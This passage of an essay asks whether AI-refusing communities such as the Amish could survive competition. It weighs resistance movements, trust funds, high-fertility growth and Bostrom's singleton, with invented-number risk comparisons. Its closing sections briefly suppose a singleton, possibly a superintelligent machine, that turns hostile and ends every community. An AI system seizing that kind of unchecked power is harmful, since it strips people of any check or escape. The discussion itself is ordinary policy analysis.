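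Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds it implausible that people would put up with this decline. New technologies have repeatedly provoked organized resistance, from the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, to the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. Countries with different laws and welfare systems will also adopt AI at different speeds, so a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely. Communities that refuse AI could therefore find allies, and some countries might stay hospitable to them for much longer than others.

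But the Luddites had little lasting effect, and Jedlička also expects that people whose living depends on AI could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" to defend it. They might then see a village that only wanted to be left alone as part of the opposition. A country that adopted AI slowly for the sake of such villages would also face Bostrom's problem, since it might fall behind countries that adopted it faster.

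### Compete now, live well later

Bostrom's play-loving workers lose because they insist on playing now. In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, Shulman (2012) considers what would happen if such people were willing to wait. He imagines two civilizations that begin settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they too could expand at nearly top speed, putting off most of the happy lives until they had secured their territory.

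Shulman was responding to a worry associated with the economist Robin Hanson, that settlers racing through space would use up most of its resources just to get ahead. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, assumes that after a million years of research, settlement technology hardly improves and almost everyone has it. No group could then win by inventing something better, so a group's success would depend heavily on the share of its resources it put into expansion. If Shulman is right, a group with good values can match its rivals' share without permanently giving up those values.

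*Should we expect the future to be good* describes a related argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Its first premise is that the people who care most about the future will have a disproportionate effect on the next generation. This favors patience, but not necessarily kindness, since a cruel movement can also save and plan ahead.

Waiting is much harder for people who refuse AI, because they value a daily way of life. A community that used AI for 50 years to get rich, intending to give it up afterward, would raise two generations who had never lived without it. It would also have no obvious time to stop. Shulman's settlers can relax when they run out of unclaimed territory, but economic competition on Earth has no end point unless defense becomes strong enough to make further growth unnecessary.

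A trust fund might let the community live without AI while outside managers invested its money in companies that used it, much as the Amish ride in cars they won't own. If the fund earned 10% a year and the community spent 5% of it, the fund would grow by 5% a year, like the group's capital in the earlier example. If the community spent only 1%, the fund would grow by 9% a year. After 50 years, a 1% share of the world's capital would then fall to about 0.6%, compared with 0.1% if the community spent 5%. The community would have less to spend each year for the first 43 years than if it had spent 5%, and more after that. It would also have to trust outsiders to manage the fund honestly and governments not to seize it. Some members might object to profiting from a technology they had rejected.

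### Could the insular groups win?

In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Hanson also expects falling birth rates to shrink the world's population and innovation to stop in about 50 to 100 years. The descendants of insular, high-fertility groups such as the Amish and Haredim would then repopulate the Earth and build a new civilization over hundreds of years. In *Are We A Tower of Babel?*, Hanson notes that such groups are already wary of crowding, easy communication and travel, which can help them stay separate.

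If the Amish kept doubling every 20 years, their 421,200 people would become about 13 million in a century and 431 million in two centuries. But a growing minority also has to keep its members. Scott Alexander's *Cultural Evolution 2* (2015) describes a race between the minority's births and the majority's power to assimilate it. His readers struggled to name a minority that had won by births alone. The Anglo-Saxons, for instance, replaced the Celts in much of England through invasion as well as births.

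AI makes Hanson's forecast less likely, and he makes an exception for a future in which human-level AI arrives soon. A shrinking population needn't stop innovation if AI does the research, as it increasingly does in AI development. High birth rates would also be a much smaller advantage against software that can copy itself in minutes. But AI might help insular groups filter out unwanted ideas far more thoroughly than a kosher phone can. That could keep more children in the community, though partly by keeping them from learning about other ways of life.

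### A power that could protect everyone

Bostrom's solution is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. A single country could tax the practices that crowd out valued ways of life and subsidize people who keep them. But if this made the country less productive, rivals that spent nothing on protection would outgrow it, and the competition would move from individuals to countries. Governments that expected this might end the protection early. A singleton would have no outside rivals, so it could accept lower productivity for as long as it chose. It could use taxes, subsidies and secure property rights to change what succeeds, and ban only the most dangerous competitors.

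A singleton could be a world government, but it could also be a superintelligent machine that people hardly notice from day to day, or a moral code that nearly everyone follows and enforces (Bostrom 2005, *What is a Singleton?*). *The Future of Human Evolution* adds a stable alliance of leading powers. By this definition, the strong coordination Assadi describes might itself be a singleton. The real disagreement is over Assadi's third condition. Bostrom thinks only a singleton could control evolution, whereas Assadi thinks a strong enough defense might make that unnecessary.

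Like the central authority in Alexander's archipelago, a singleton strong enough to protect every community could also crush them all. When an ordinary country becomes oppressive, its people may be able to leave, as the Amish left Europe for North America. The country may also fall behind its neighbors, or its citizens may see that others live better and demand reform. Bostrom acknowledges that none of these checks would work against a bad singleton, and that surveillance could make one permanent. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, adds that a totalitarian world government could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone. A singleton could also end a way of life without being cruel, for example by acting on a sincere belief that every child deserves an AI tutor.

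Suppose, using invented numbers, that each protected community in a world of separate states has a 1% chance a year of permanently losing its protection. After 50 years, about 61% would still be protected. A singleton that had a 20% chance of being hostile from the start, but otherwise protected everyone forever, would give each community an 80% chance of keeping its protection. That is better than separate states over any period longer than about 22 years. But if a friendly singleton also had a 1% chance a year of turning hostile, it would be worse than separate states over any period. It would also put all the communities at risk together. A hostile singleton could end every one, while among 100 communities in separate states, some would almost certainly survive.

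Assadi thinks promoting coordination may be better than promoting world government. If several powers had to agree before acting, they would find it harder to crush a community, but they might also be slower to rescue one. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it, but those societies would survive only as long as the singleton wanted them to.

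In 2005 Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, whether or not anyone set out to protect small communities. The singleton's founding rules would then matter enormously to those communities. *The Future of Human Evolution* describes a hypothetical war for resources in which each coalition bargains for allies. Some of those who value things besides efficiency make a deal with the side that eventually wins. If the winners can bind themselves permanently, these allies are permanently safe. A community that refuses AI has little to offer such a coalition, but it also asks for very little. As with the guarantees for abstaining states, its best chance of getting a permanent promise would be before anyone had won.
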